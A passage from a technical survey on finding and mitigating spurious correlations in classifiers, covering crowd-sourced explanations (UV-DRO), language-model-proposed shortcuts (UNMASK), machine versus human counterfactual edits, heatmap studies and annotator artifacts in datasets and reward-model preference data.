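The crowd answers raised accuracy by 5 points, compared with 9 for the true transformations. A comparison with a shuffled version, which used the same loss but assigned the same answers to the wrong images, showed that the gain came from the information in the answers. When the researchers shuffled between 2% and 75% of the answers, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share shuffled.

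This was an easy test of free-text elicitation, because workers already knew from the question that the missing variable was a transformation, and they could see it in the image once they knew the label. Their task was closer to labelling a suspected feature in their own words than to thinking of an unknown cause. A developer who knew this much could also have rotated some training images without asking workers.

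The chosen α of 0.2 didn't formally cover the test set either. Only 10% of the training images were upside down, so a subpopulation making up 20% of the training data could be at most half upside down. The gain must therefore have come from giving upside-down images more weight in general, and perhaps from the upper bound being conservative. In an earlier test with 5% of the training images upside down, supplying the true rotations raised accuracy by 15 points.

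### Police stops in two boroughs

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict whether a stop by New York police led to an arrest, using records from 2003 to 2014. The features were officers' reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements", and the unmeasured variable was the borough. The training set had 2,000 stops, 80% from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn, and the test set had only stops in Brooklyn.

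Workers saw a description of each stop, including the person's race and gender, and whether the police had made an arrest. The researchers asked them what factors had led to the stop and its outcome. They did not ask about location, and thought workers were unlikely to guess it.

Standard training was 60.5% accurate in Brooklyn, and UV-DRO with the crowd answers was 62% accurate. This 1.5-point gain is nearly half of the gain from supplying the true borough. Shuffled answers and other worst-case methods gave no gain.

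To find out why the answers helped, Srivastava and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the borough. It was right 61.3% of the time with the officers' reasons alone and 64.8% of the time with words from the answers added. They concluded that the answers contained extra information about location.

The third result suggests a simpler explanation, because adding the arrest label instead of the answers raised accuracy to 65.9%, slightly more than the answers did. Workers were explaining an outcome they already knew, so their answers often reveal it. The answers might therefore carry no information about location beyond whether the police made an arrest. Shuffling the answers doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between each answer and the outcome. A better control would replace every answer with "arrested" or "not arrested" and run UV-DRO again. One of the other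 worst-case methods allowed any shift in features and labels and didn't succeed, but it had no smoothness constraint.

The gain may also have come from race and gender. Workers saw both, but the paper's appendix lists only the officers' observations as inputs to the classifier. If the workers' answers helped because they reflected race, the researchers could have defined the subpopulations by recorded race at no cost.

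### Answers that reflect beliefs about policing

The words most closely linked to each borough also raise doubts about what the answers measure. "Discrimination", "racist", "homeless", "unrelated" and "cleared" pointed to Brooklyn, and "weapon", "armed", "gang", "dangerous" and "witness" pointed to Manhattan. The researchers suggest that such words could help people discover which unmeasured variables cause spurious correlations. But the list could partly reflect different arrest rates in the two sets of records, since people would naturally use "cleared" to explain why someone was not arrested and "armed" to explain why someone was.

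Workers' explanations could also reflect what they believe about race and crime. In one record, someone reported a Black man as suspicious, and the police did not arrest him. A worker explained that the person who reported him was racist. The worker couldn't know this from the record, but it may be true, and earlier research on these records found that police stopped members of racial minorities more often for less serious observations.

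A stereotype can still help robustness if it varies with the true variable, since the bound requires only that the two correspond. But it can also lead the method to protect the wrong examples. If workers explain identical stops differently depending on race, the method treats those stops as further apart than they are. Srivastava and colleagues did not report accuracy by race, so we can't tell from their results whether the workers' answers made the classifier more or less fair.

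### Cost and scale

Both crowd experiments used linear models and small datasets because annotation was expensive. Collecting two free-text answers for each of 4,000 images produced a gain of five points. The method needs these answers for the whole training set, whereas refitting a model's last layer needs labels only for a smaller held-out set.

Computation is another obstacle because the method compares every pair of examples, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. The 4,000 digits produce 16 million ordered pairs, while CelebA's 162,770 training photographs would produce about 26 billion. A developer could probably reduce the number of comparisons by comparing only near neighbours or by working in small batches, but the paper tests neither.

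The estimate of the worst-case loss also improves slowly with more data. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the inputs. With only ten dimensions, halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many examples. This is a worst-case rate, and real images vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests.

UV-DRO would probably need strong regularisation with a deep network, as group DRO did. Even with logistic regression, UV-DRO worked best with a penalty of 50 on large weights in both crowd experiments, compared with 25 (digits) and 0 (police stops) for standard training.

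### Related work since 2020

No later study seems to have repeated these experiments or extended UV-DRO directly, so the evidence for it is still one simulation and two small crowd tasks. Several newer methods make a similar assumption about unmeasured variables but deal with them differently.

One option is to assume how strong the unmeasured variables are, without identifying them. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, add a penalty to the estimated test loss that grows with this assumed strength. Their unmeasured variables also include information that is in a text but missing from the model's representation of it. On two real datasets, training with a moderate penalty improved performance on the test distribution, but increasing the penalty further eventually made it worse. The method doesn't require anyone to annotate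 the data, but someone has to choose the strength, and the best value was about 0.8 for a dataset of emotional language and 0.06 for one of hate speech.

Recording a related variable may be simpler than asking people. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated data in which the outcome rises with a feature in every environment but falls with it in a regression on the pooled data. Methods designed for robustness, including group DRO, made similar errors. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden confounder improved predictions in new environments. Unlike the answers in UV-DRO, such a feature must be available at test time. Prashant and Ribeiro (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, also use one additional variable instead of human answers, and report better results than earlier methods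 on several benchmarks.

The most similar use of annotation comes from medicine. In *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records*, Arno and Demeester (2025) propose that experts annotate confounders, such as symptoms mentioned only in a doctor's notes, during training. The trained model uses ordinary records to rank patients by how much they would benefit from a treatment. The annotations were simulated, so the results don't show how well real experts would do, but the experiments did test the effect of errors. On synthetic records, the ranking score was −0.56 with correct annotations (lower is better) and −0.51 for the best methods without any. Replacing 10% of the annotations with random values gave −0.53, and replacing 25% gave −0.49, which is worse than not annotating. Leaving out one relevant confounder removed the advantage, while adding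 five irrelevant ones had almost no effect. If the same applies to free-text answers, annotators should mention a doubtful cause rather than omit it.

Models can also be trained to write free-text explanations themselves. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Alexis Ross and colleagues (2022) used human-written explanations to train language models of six sizes to produce explanations along with their predictions. This sometimes made the models more robust when training data was scarce, but tended to make them less robust with more data.

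More recent work asks language models to suggest the missing causes. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 to name an unrecorded confounder and estimate its value for each person. Like the crowd workers, the language model is shown the outcome. The aim is to estimate the effect of a treatment. For job training, the suggested confounders included access to childcare and a criminal record. The paper claims consistent improvements, but in its main results the error measures fell in 59 of 80 comparisons and rose in 20. In one test of job training, the error in the estimated effect rose from 0.147 to 0.322 with GPT-4o's suggestions and fell to 0.066 with DeepSeek-R1's.

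The choice of language model also affects which causes come up. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), four models each suggested three unmeasured confounders for published health studies. The suggestions were all plausible but differed in detail. For a study of environmental health, three models suggested diet, but one specified fish, another fruit and vegetables, and the third sodium and potassium.

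## Putting language models in the annotator's place

Besides suggesting missing causes, language models can mark evidence, as in the knee X-ray experiment of Koebler and colleagues. Other researchers have used them to propose suspect features, label those features in each example and rewrite examples.

### Suspects written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated everything from naming a suspect to supplying the group labels. A language model writes each suspect as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such test checks whether a hypothesis contains a word like "never" or "nothing". The method has seven steps:

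1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time. For each batch it proposes up to five patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task, with a test for each.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each test matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites those that don't. The program then removes near-duplicates.
3. The program runs the tests on the examples and keeps those that go with a label in 70% of the data and again in the other 30%. It merges tests that tend to be true of the same examples, then selects the ten with the best scores.
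4. For each test, it looks at examples that have the pattern but not the associated label. If the classifier doesn't predict that label unusually often, the program drops the test.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The test must return false on the edited text, and Qwen3-32B, which doesn't see the label, must arrive at the same one.
6. The program compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edits. A feature counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by at least 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
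7. The remaining tests sort the training data into groups by label and by presence of the feature.

Step 3 measures association with the odds ratio. In the MultiNLI sample, 53% of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs. The odds of contradiction are 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 with a negation word and 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 without one, so the ratio is about 2.9, above the program's minimum of 1.5.

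On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, 172 of which reached the statistical filter. The language-model calls for the whole run cost $9.54. Running code is also more reliable than asking a model whether a pattern is present. Qwen3-32B's answers matched the code's output 93.9% of the time for ten simple patterns, but only 84.8% for patterns that combined several conditions.

### Results on inference and toxic comments

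The ten MultiNLI features included the familiar shortcuts, such as shared words for entailment and negation for contradiction. Finding these is weak evidence that the method can discover unknown shortcuts, because GPT-4o was probably trained on text about MultiNLI's artifacts, and the prompt mentioned word overlap and length ratios as examples of what the code could check.

BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. The feature that neither seemed to use had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. It combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but they had only 27 edited examples for this feature. The average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for two features that passed, so the sample may have been too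 small.

They then tested the debiased classifiers on HANS (2019), the inference test that Ren and Xiong also used. Every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, but half of the hypotheses don't follow from their premises. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer thanked the judge". A classifier that equates shared words with entailment therefore scores 50%. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. The debiased BERT still got only 19% to 55% of the non-entailments right, depending on their type.

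The gain on HANS came from product of experts, a method that trains the classifier together with a small model whose only input is the test results. The classifier learns less from examples that the small model can already label. Refitting BERT's last layer on the same groups lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the drop to keeping the earlier layers fixed. But Kirichenko and colleagues improved BERT on MultiNLI by refitting only the last layer, so there must be another reason, perhaps the pooling of groups from nine different features.

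Last-layer retraining worked well on CivilComments. The table shows BERT's results with suspects from different sources:

| Source of the suspects | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Associated words, with UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.1% | 89.7% |
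| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

The last result matches the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-labelled groups. Ravuru and Srivastava took that figure from the earlier paper without repeating the experiment, so differences in training could account for a point or two either way. The filtering does seem to matter, since GPT-4o's unfiltered suggestions did little better than a list of ten words.

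### The null result on sentiment

The researchers also applied the method to two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST-2. The statistical filter selected ten features for each, and nearly all were lists of opinion words such as "superb" and "terrible". Eight of the IMDb features and five of the SST-2 features occurred often enough to test with edits. By the method's criterion, BERT used none of these, and removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one point on average.

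Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a text's sentiment label should depend on its words of praise and blame. There was therefore no reason to remove a model's reliance on these features. When the researchers tried it anyway, accuracy barely changed on IMDb (91.9% after last-layer retraining, compared with 92.1% before) and fell from 79.0% to 75.3% on Twitter posts.

But the result doesn't show that the method can identify core features. GPT-4o had to remove words like "superb" while keeping the reviewer's opinion, so the edited review praised the film in other words. BERT still classified it as positive, so BERT didn't depend on those particular words. Removing a spurious feature that BERT didn't use would have given the same result.

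### Labelling attributes in photographs

A vision-language model can label attributes that a keyword search can't find, such as the background of a photograph. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors so that an image lies close to a description of it. The method compares each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and labels it with the closest one. This labelling requires no training on the dataset, but someone still has to name the suspected attribute and its possible values.

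The researchers then used the labels to adapt CLIP itself as a classifier. They kept its networks fixed and adjusted only the text prompts for the classes, giving more weight to small groups and groups the classifier got wrong. The table compares the results with ordinary prompt tuning and with group DRO, which used the true labels. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

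| Dataset | Accuracy of CLIP's attribute labels, worst group | Ordinary tuning, worst group | Tuning with CLIP's labels, worst group | Group DRO with true labels, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 58.4% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| CelebA | 97.1% | 23.9% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| MetaShift | 85.3% | 90.8% | 93.8% | 92.8% |

These results are for the larger of two versions of CLIP. Clustering the images by their features, without naming an attribute, gave much worse labels, with a worst-group accuracy of 17.9% on Waterbirds and 13.3% on MetaShift.

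CLIP mislabelled the background for 28% of one Waterbirds group, yet the final classifier scored within a point of group DRO. This fits earlier evidence that training can work despite many wrong group labels. But the two methods also weight the groups differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. With the smaller CLIP model, the gap to group DRO on Waterbirds was 2.5 points.

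### Finding suspects in photographs

Language models can also propose the attributes. SpurLens, which Hosseini and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses GPT-4 to suggest objects that might serve as spurious cues and an object detector to find them in photographs. It then compares a model's accuracy on photographs with and without the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this measures a correlation rather than the effect of the cue. For instance, cats photographed beside keyboards may also be closer to the camera and better lit than cats in other photographs, and either difference could make them easier to recognise.

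Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, look for suspects in image captions. Their program extracts phrases such as "a beaming face" and "a big smile", and groups those with similar meanings into one feature. It then measures how often two features occur together. If a captions mention both features, b only the first, c only the second and d neither, the correlation is

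φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose that among 1,000 captions, 90 mention both a kite and a person, 10 only a kite, 410 only a person and 490 neither. Then the correlation φ between kites and people is 40,000/150,000, or 0.27. In MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the actual correlation was 0.10. A classifier was 97.9% accurate on kites photographed with a person and 94.7% accurate on kites photographed without one.

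A person then reviews the most correlated pairs and picks only those that could do harm. For example, visible teeth correlate with smiling, but a smile detector should keep that correlation. For the chosen pairs, the program reweights the images so that the spurious feature is equally common with and without the target.

Zhang and colleagues describe the human step as optional in the sense that the program will reweight any pair it is given, but the program can't choose the pairs that matter for the task. The captions, however, don't have to come from people. Captions written by LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, led to broadly the same correlations.

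### Do generated edits change the label?

Rewriting is the most expensive of the human tasks, so replacing the writers would save the most money. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen et al., 2023) compared human and machine edits as training data for detecting harmful language such as sexism and hate speech. The machine edits came from ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, an earlier counterfactual generator. Models trained on human edits performed best on data from other sources, and those trained on ChatGPT's edits were a close second. An important reason for the difference was that the machine edits often changed too little to flip the label.

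In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured this problem directly. They used five open models from 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two prompting methods to edit news articles, film reviews and SNLI pairs. Each combination of model, prompting method and dataset had 45 edits. Ninety people then labelled the edited texts, at least two per text, without being told which label the model had aimed for. An edit counted as successful if the label they chose differed from the original.

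| Dataset | Share of edits that changed the label, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| News topics | 62–87% |
| Film reviews | 42–73% |
| SNLI | 100% |

The SNLI figure is less impressive than it looks because any change of label counts as a success, even if a model tries to turn an entailment into a contradiction but produces a neutral pair. The low figure for film reviews is more worrying. Kaushik and colleagues rejected only about 2% of their human revisions, although they judged full-length reviews and worded the task differently. Larger models weren't always better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did worse on film reviews than the 8-billion version with both prompting methods.

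Developers could use another language model to filter out the failures, but Wang and colleagues found that this works poorly. They compared 15 judge models with the human answers, and even the best judge's success rate differed from the human one by an average of 22.78 points. The judges missed many successful edits in SNLI. On film reviews, they usually counted too many edits as successful, by up to 43 points. (The paper describes these differences as the judge's rate minus the human rate, but that would give rates above 100% for SNLI, so the subtraction must go the other way.)

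The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on each dataset were among the most accurate classifiers of ordinary examples but often judged edits badly. They may have learned the spurious correlations that the edits are meant to break.

### Filtering the edits

A stricter filter can help. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (December 2025), a program first finds pairs of words in SNLI hypotheses that predict a label. The score of a word pair w for label l is

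log(number of times w occurs with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

The first factor favours common phrases, but the logarithm stops very common ones such as "in the" from dominating the list. "Nobody is" ranks first for contradiction because it occurs 1,784 times with that label and never with another.

GPT-5-mini then rewrites the premise, but not the hypothesis, to change the label. For example, if the hypothesis is "the boys are outside", it moves their trampoline inside. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each edit, and the program discards it unless they agree. The training set contains 14,631 edits with their originals. It also includes an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, with different pairs in each pass through the data, so that the classifier doesn't forget the original task.

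The study measured consistency, how often a classifier gets both the original and its edit right. For ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so the classifier may have partly learned GPT-5-mini's editing patterns. The gain is weak evidence of how the edits compare with human ones.

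In UNMASK, GPT-4o had a different task, which was to make edits that preserved the label. The edits also had to pass an independent check, and a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had the right label. Some of the failures were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

### Human edits as a standard

So far, researchers have judged machine edits by comparing them with human edits. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) question this standard in *LIBERTy*, a paper on explanations of classifiers, not on training data. To measure how much a concept such as gender affects a prediction, a researcher can change that concept in a text and see how the prediction changes. CEBaB, a 2022 dataset, contains restaurant reviews that people edited for this purpose. In a 2023 study, edits by language models gave better estimates of the effects in CEBaB than other explanation methods did.

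Toker and colleagues instead created texts by a process they controlled. For job applications, they wrote equations in which gender affects education and work experience, which affect how qualified the applicant is. GPT-4o turned each set of values into a personal statement, using a fixed template and details about an invented author. To change an applicant's gender, the researchers recalculated everything that depends on it, and GPT-4o rewrote the statement with the same template and author details. The new statement may therefore describe a different education, while an editor asked to change the gender might replace only a few words.

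By this standard, edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Their average error across three datasets and five classifiers was 0.55, where zero is perfect. The best method, with an error of 0.34, searched existing texts for similar ones in which the concept had the desired value, rather than writing new text.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because people and models edit in the same way. Both make small changes based on rough assumptions about what should change, and the resulting edits may not follow the process that produced the data. If so, agreement between human and model edits is not evidence that either is right.

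One of the paper's experiments doesn't support this explanation, though it is plausible. If Gemini's main fault was ignoring the consequences of a change, a prompt to let them vary should reduce its error, and a prompt to keep everything else fixed should increase it. On the job applications, the prompt to keep everything else fixed gave the lowest error, 0.54. The prompt to let the consequences vary gave 0.57, although the paper calls it the best. Style could be part of the problem, because the search method could draw on the original texts, which GPT-4o wrote, while Gemini wrote its own edits.

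The objection also applies only partly to training data, because the problem arises only with effects of the label itself, such as a cough that stays in the text after an editor changes the diagnosis from influenza to migraine. Joshi and He described this problem with unedited core features, and both machine and human edits can have it even when they flip the label.

### Decisions that still need a person

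The most important decision is whether a feature is spurious. On CivilComments, the UNMASK feature with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. GPT-4o had proposed the insults as irrelevant to the task, but they are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The later steps could only show that the insults correlate with the label and that BERT uses them, and both are also true of core features. A person reading the list of ten features could have removed this one.

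Someone also has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. With product-of-experts training on CivilComments, for all eight identities in the test, the classifier that used UNMASK's features was more accurate on harmless comments than the one that used the word list, but less accurate on toxic comments. The UNMASK classifier is better if the main concern is wrongly removing what people write about their own religion, and the word-list classifier is better if the main concern is failing to catch abuse. Worst-group accuracy was higher with the word list (69.3% versus 66.0%), but that measure gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake.

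UNMASK needed no demographic annotation for training, but the researchers could measure worst-group accuracy only because human annotators had already recorded which identities each comment mentions. Comparing the ten features with those records also showed that GPT-4o had missed two of the eight identities, "male" and "female".

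## Which spurious correlations annotators miss

People overlook some shortcuts, just as GPT-4o did. Sometimes they can't see the signal, or see it but don't suspect it. They may also disagree about whether a feature is spurious, or create the correlation themselves while producing the data.

### Signals that people cannot see

X-ray machines differ in ways that a doctor may never notice but a network can detect. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found that a model trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, describes a similar problem in models for COVID-19. The metal token in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues was visible, but other traces of a hospital may not be.

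An invented example shows how much such a trace can help a model. Hospital A supplies 100 chest X-rays, 40 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 100, 2 of them from patients with pneumonia. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every patient from A a higher score than every patient from B. If we pick one ill and one healthy patient at random and count ties as half, the ill patient has the higher score 79% of the time. Within either hospital, the model does no better than chance.

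Heatmaps work poorly for finding faint spurious signals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur to the training images of one class. They used X-rays of hands (labelled by bone age) and knees (labelled by severity of arthritis), and photographs of ten dog breeds. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

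The researchers then compared each faulty model's heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the added signal. On their scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. Over four heatmap methods and three tasks, the scores were 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison with blurred hand X-rays, so the blur figures need some caution.)

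The heatmaps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to models that did not use the tag, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal one still ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. A person who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model used it.

Written records are more useful than eyesight for dealing with spurious correlations that involve scanners or hospitals. If the image file lists the scanner, a developer can balance the groups by scanner even though nobody can see the difference, but only if someone thinks to suspect the scanner.

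### Visible signals that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, of whom 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, 97 had some familiarity with the field and 52 had none. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of the classifiers relied on an added signal. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals.

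Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations:

- a heatmap
- concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that someone has defined with example images
- the training images with the most influence on the prediction

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
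|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty models. Among warned participants, only those given concept scores rejected them.

The ratings are slightly more encouraging than this conclusion. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty models a point below the sound ones, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people less confident, though a rating of 3 doesn't show strong concern. The medians are also rough, since people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty models to the sound ones, which makes little sense. Specialists might do better than this mixed group, but the study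 doesn't report their ratings separately.

A heatmap or a list of influential images can reveal a hospital tag only if the viewer starts from an image that has one, and concept scores can reveal it only if someone proposes the tag as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues considered a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

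*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It introduces a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. Both papers could be right, because an explanation can contain traces of a shortcut that a person looking at it doesn't notice.

Some shortcuts in text are ordinary words that few people would suspect. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested all 28,000 words in SNLI for association with a label. They found strong statistical evidence for "nobody" and "sleeping", but also for much more ordinary words. "For" and "to" were the two strongest signs of a neutral pair, and "there" was the strongest sign of entailment. The association with "to" probably comes from the workers' habit of adding a purpose to neutral sentences.

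Models pick up these weak associations. The researchers tested an SNLI-trained model on single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the most associated words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

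Testing a finished model also requires someone to suspect a spurious correlation first. In the invariance tests that Feder and colleagues describe, an analyst must choose a property that should not matter, change it, and check whether the prediction changes.

### Features that are neither plainly core nor plainly spurious

Suppose a classifier learns from book reviews that "boring" indicates a negative opinion. An annotator who marks the evidence in those reviews will mark the word, and an editor who reverses the opinion will replace it. Both treat it as a core feature, which is correct for books. But in an appliance review, "a boring kettle that has worked for ten years" is praise. The word therefore meets only half of the definition of a spurious correlation, because it fails outside book reviews but is part of what makes the label apply to a book.

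Gardner and colleagues would call the correlation spurious even for books. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually goes with a positive opinion, but it can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader considers the whole sentence. They argue that the correlation therefore reflects how often people use the word in each of these ways, and that a test of language understanding should remove it. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate predictions on film reviews has good reason to use the correlation.

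Ravuru and Srivastava take almost the opposite view, since they count words like "superb" in film reviews as part of what the task measures.

Eisenstein accepts part of each position. He shows that a word can be correlated with a label for at least three reasons. In reviews of restaurants, these could be:

- Reviewers happen to like pizza, so "pizza" goes with praise.
- Reviewers use "wasn't" more often in complaints than in praise.
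- Reviewers seldom negate their adjectives, so "delicious" usually means that the food was good.

Changing "wasn't" or "delicious" can reverse the opinion, so only the first correlation is spurious by the causal definition. All three correlations would disappear only if reviewers praised every dish equally often and negated exactly half of their adjectives, whatever their opinion, which almost never happens in real text.

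A word can also affect the correct label without being correlated with it. If reviewers wrote "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, no single word would predict the opinion, yet changing any of these words would reverse it. Schwartz and Stanovsky similarly object that complete balance would leave a model nothing to learn. Eisenstein treats a correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious. Gardner and colleagues' statistical test can therefore produce a list of candidates, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which are spurious.

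*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no effect on the label from features that affect it but also correlate with it in undesirable ways. A model should ignore the first kind completely. The paper argues that the second kind is harder to handle and more common in most language tasks, and that forcing a model to ignore those features would be a mistake. For example, a model needs to read a negation word in an inference pair, but shouldn't treat it as proof of a contradiction.

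A yes-or-no question about a feature has no good answer when the feature's meaning depends on what is being reviewed. Two careful annotators could disagree about "boring" because one is thinking of books and the other of kettles. It would help to ask about a specific use, such as whether the word would mean the same thing in a review of an appliance.

### Correlations that annotators create

Annotators can't easily notice their own habits. The people who wrote the negation words in SNLI were following the instructions and probably saw nothing odd in any single sentence they wrote.

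Gardner and colleagues give a simple model of how a mild habit becomes a correlation. Imagine a writer who thinks of sentences in which "amazing" is positive half the time and negative half the time. Whenever the sentence is negative, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the sentences with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.2, the share is 56%. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't bring it back to 50%, but does make it easier to detect. The usual test statistic is

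z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n),

where p is the observed share and n the number of sentences with the word. At 56%, z is about 1.1 for 100 sentences, which could easily be chance, and about 11 for 10,000, which could not. Large datasets therefore contain many more detectable artifacts than small ones, even if the writers are no more biased.

Hiring more writers can reduce spurious correlations, because habits that differ between writers tend to cancel out. Habits that all the writers share don't, and Gardner and colleagues mention social stereotypes, ordinary word frequencies and the wording of the instructions as likely causes of these shared habits. They suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include.

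Annotators' writing habits can also identify them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that models can learn to recognize who wrote an example. A model can then use the writer's identity to predict the label if, for instance, one prolific worker writes unusually long contradictions. A test set won't reveal this problem if the same workers wrote the training and test examples. A developer can check for it by testing on examples from workers who contributed nothing to the training set.

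Editing doesn't automatically remove such correlations. Gardner and colleagues examined edited film reviews and edited BoolQ questions without their originals. The film edits always reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many word-label correlations as the originals. For a typical word, the BoolQ edits changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost all of the correlations disappeared. Gardner and colleagues recommend that editors change the label in about half of their edits. If the dataset also includes the originals, as in the data of Kaushik and colleagues, reversing every label does balance the words that editors leave unchanged.

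### Choosing between two answers

Annotators also create correlations when they write nothing and only state a preference. Developers of chatbots show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict these choices. If a is the answer that the person chose, b the other one and s the score, the loss for one comparison is usually

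−log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))) ].

The reward model's loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, so any shortcut in the reward model can affect how the chatbot writes.

Suppose people choose the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. A reward model whose only input is which answer is longer can lower its loss by scoring that answer higher by log(600/400), or 0.41. The longer answers may have been more complete, and an annotator who judges each pair separately may have a good reason for every choice. The association with length therefore becomes visible only when someone counts how often the longer answer was chosen across many pairs. Singhal and colleagues (2024) reported a correlation between length and reward.

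Ravuru and Srivastava looked for similar features in RewardBench 2, a six-part preference benchmark from 2025. They used only the steps of UNMASK that propose features and test them statistically. The table gives some of the associations they found. The last column is derived from the paper's odds ratios.

| Part | Feature of the answer | Outcome | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
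| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Safety | Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | Chosen | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 47% | 24% |

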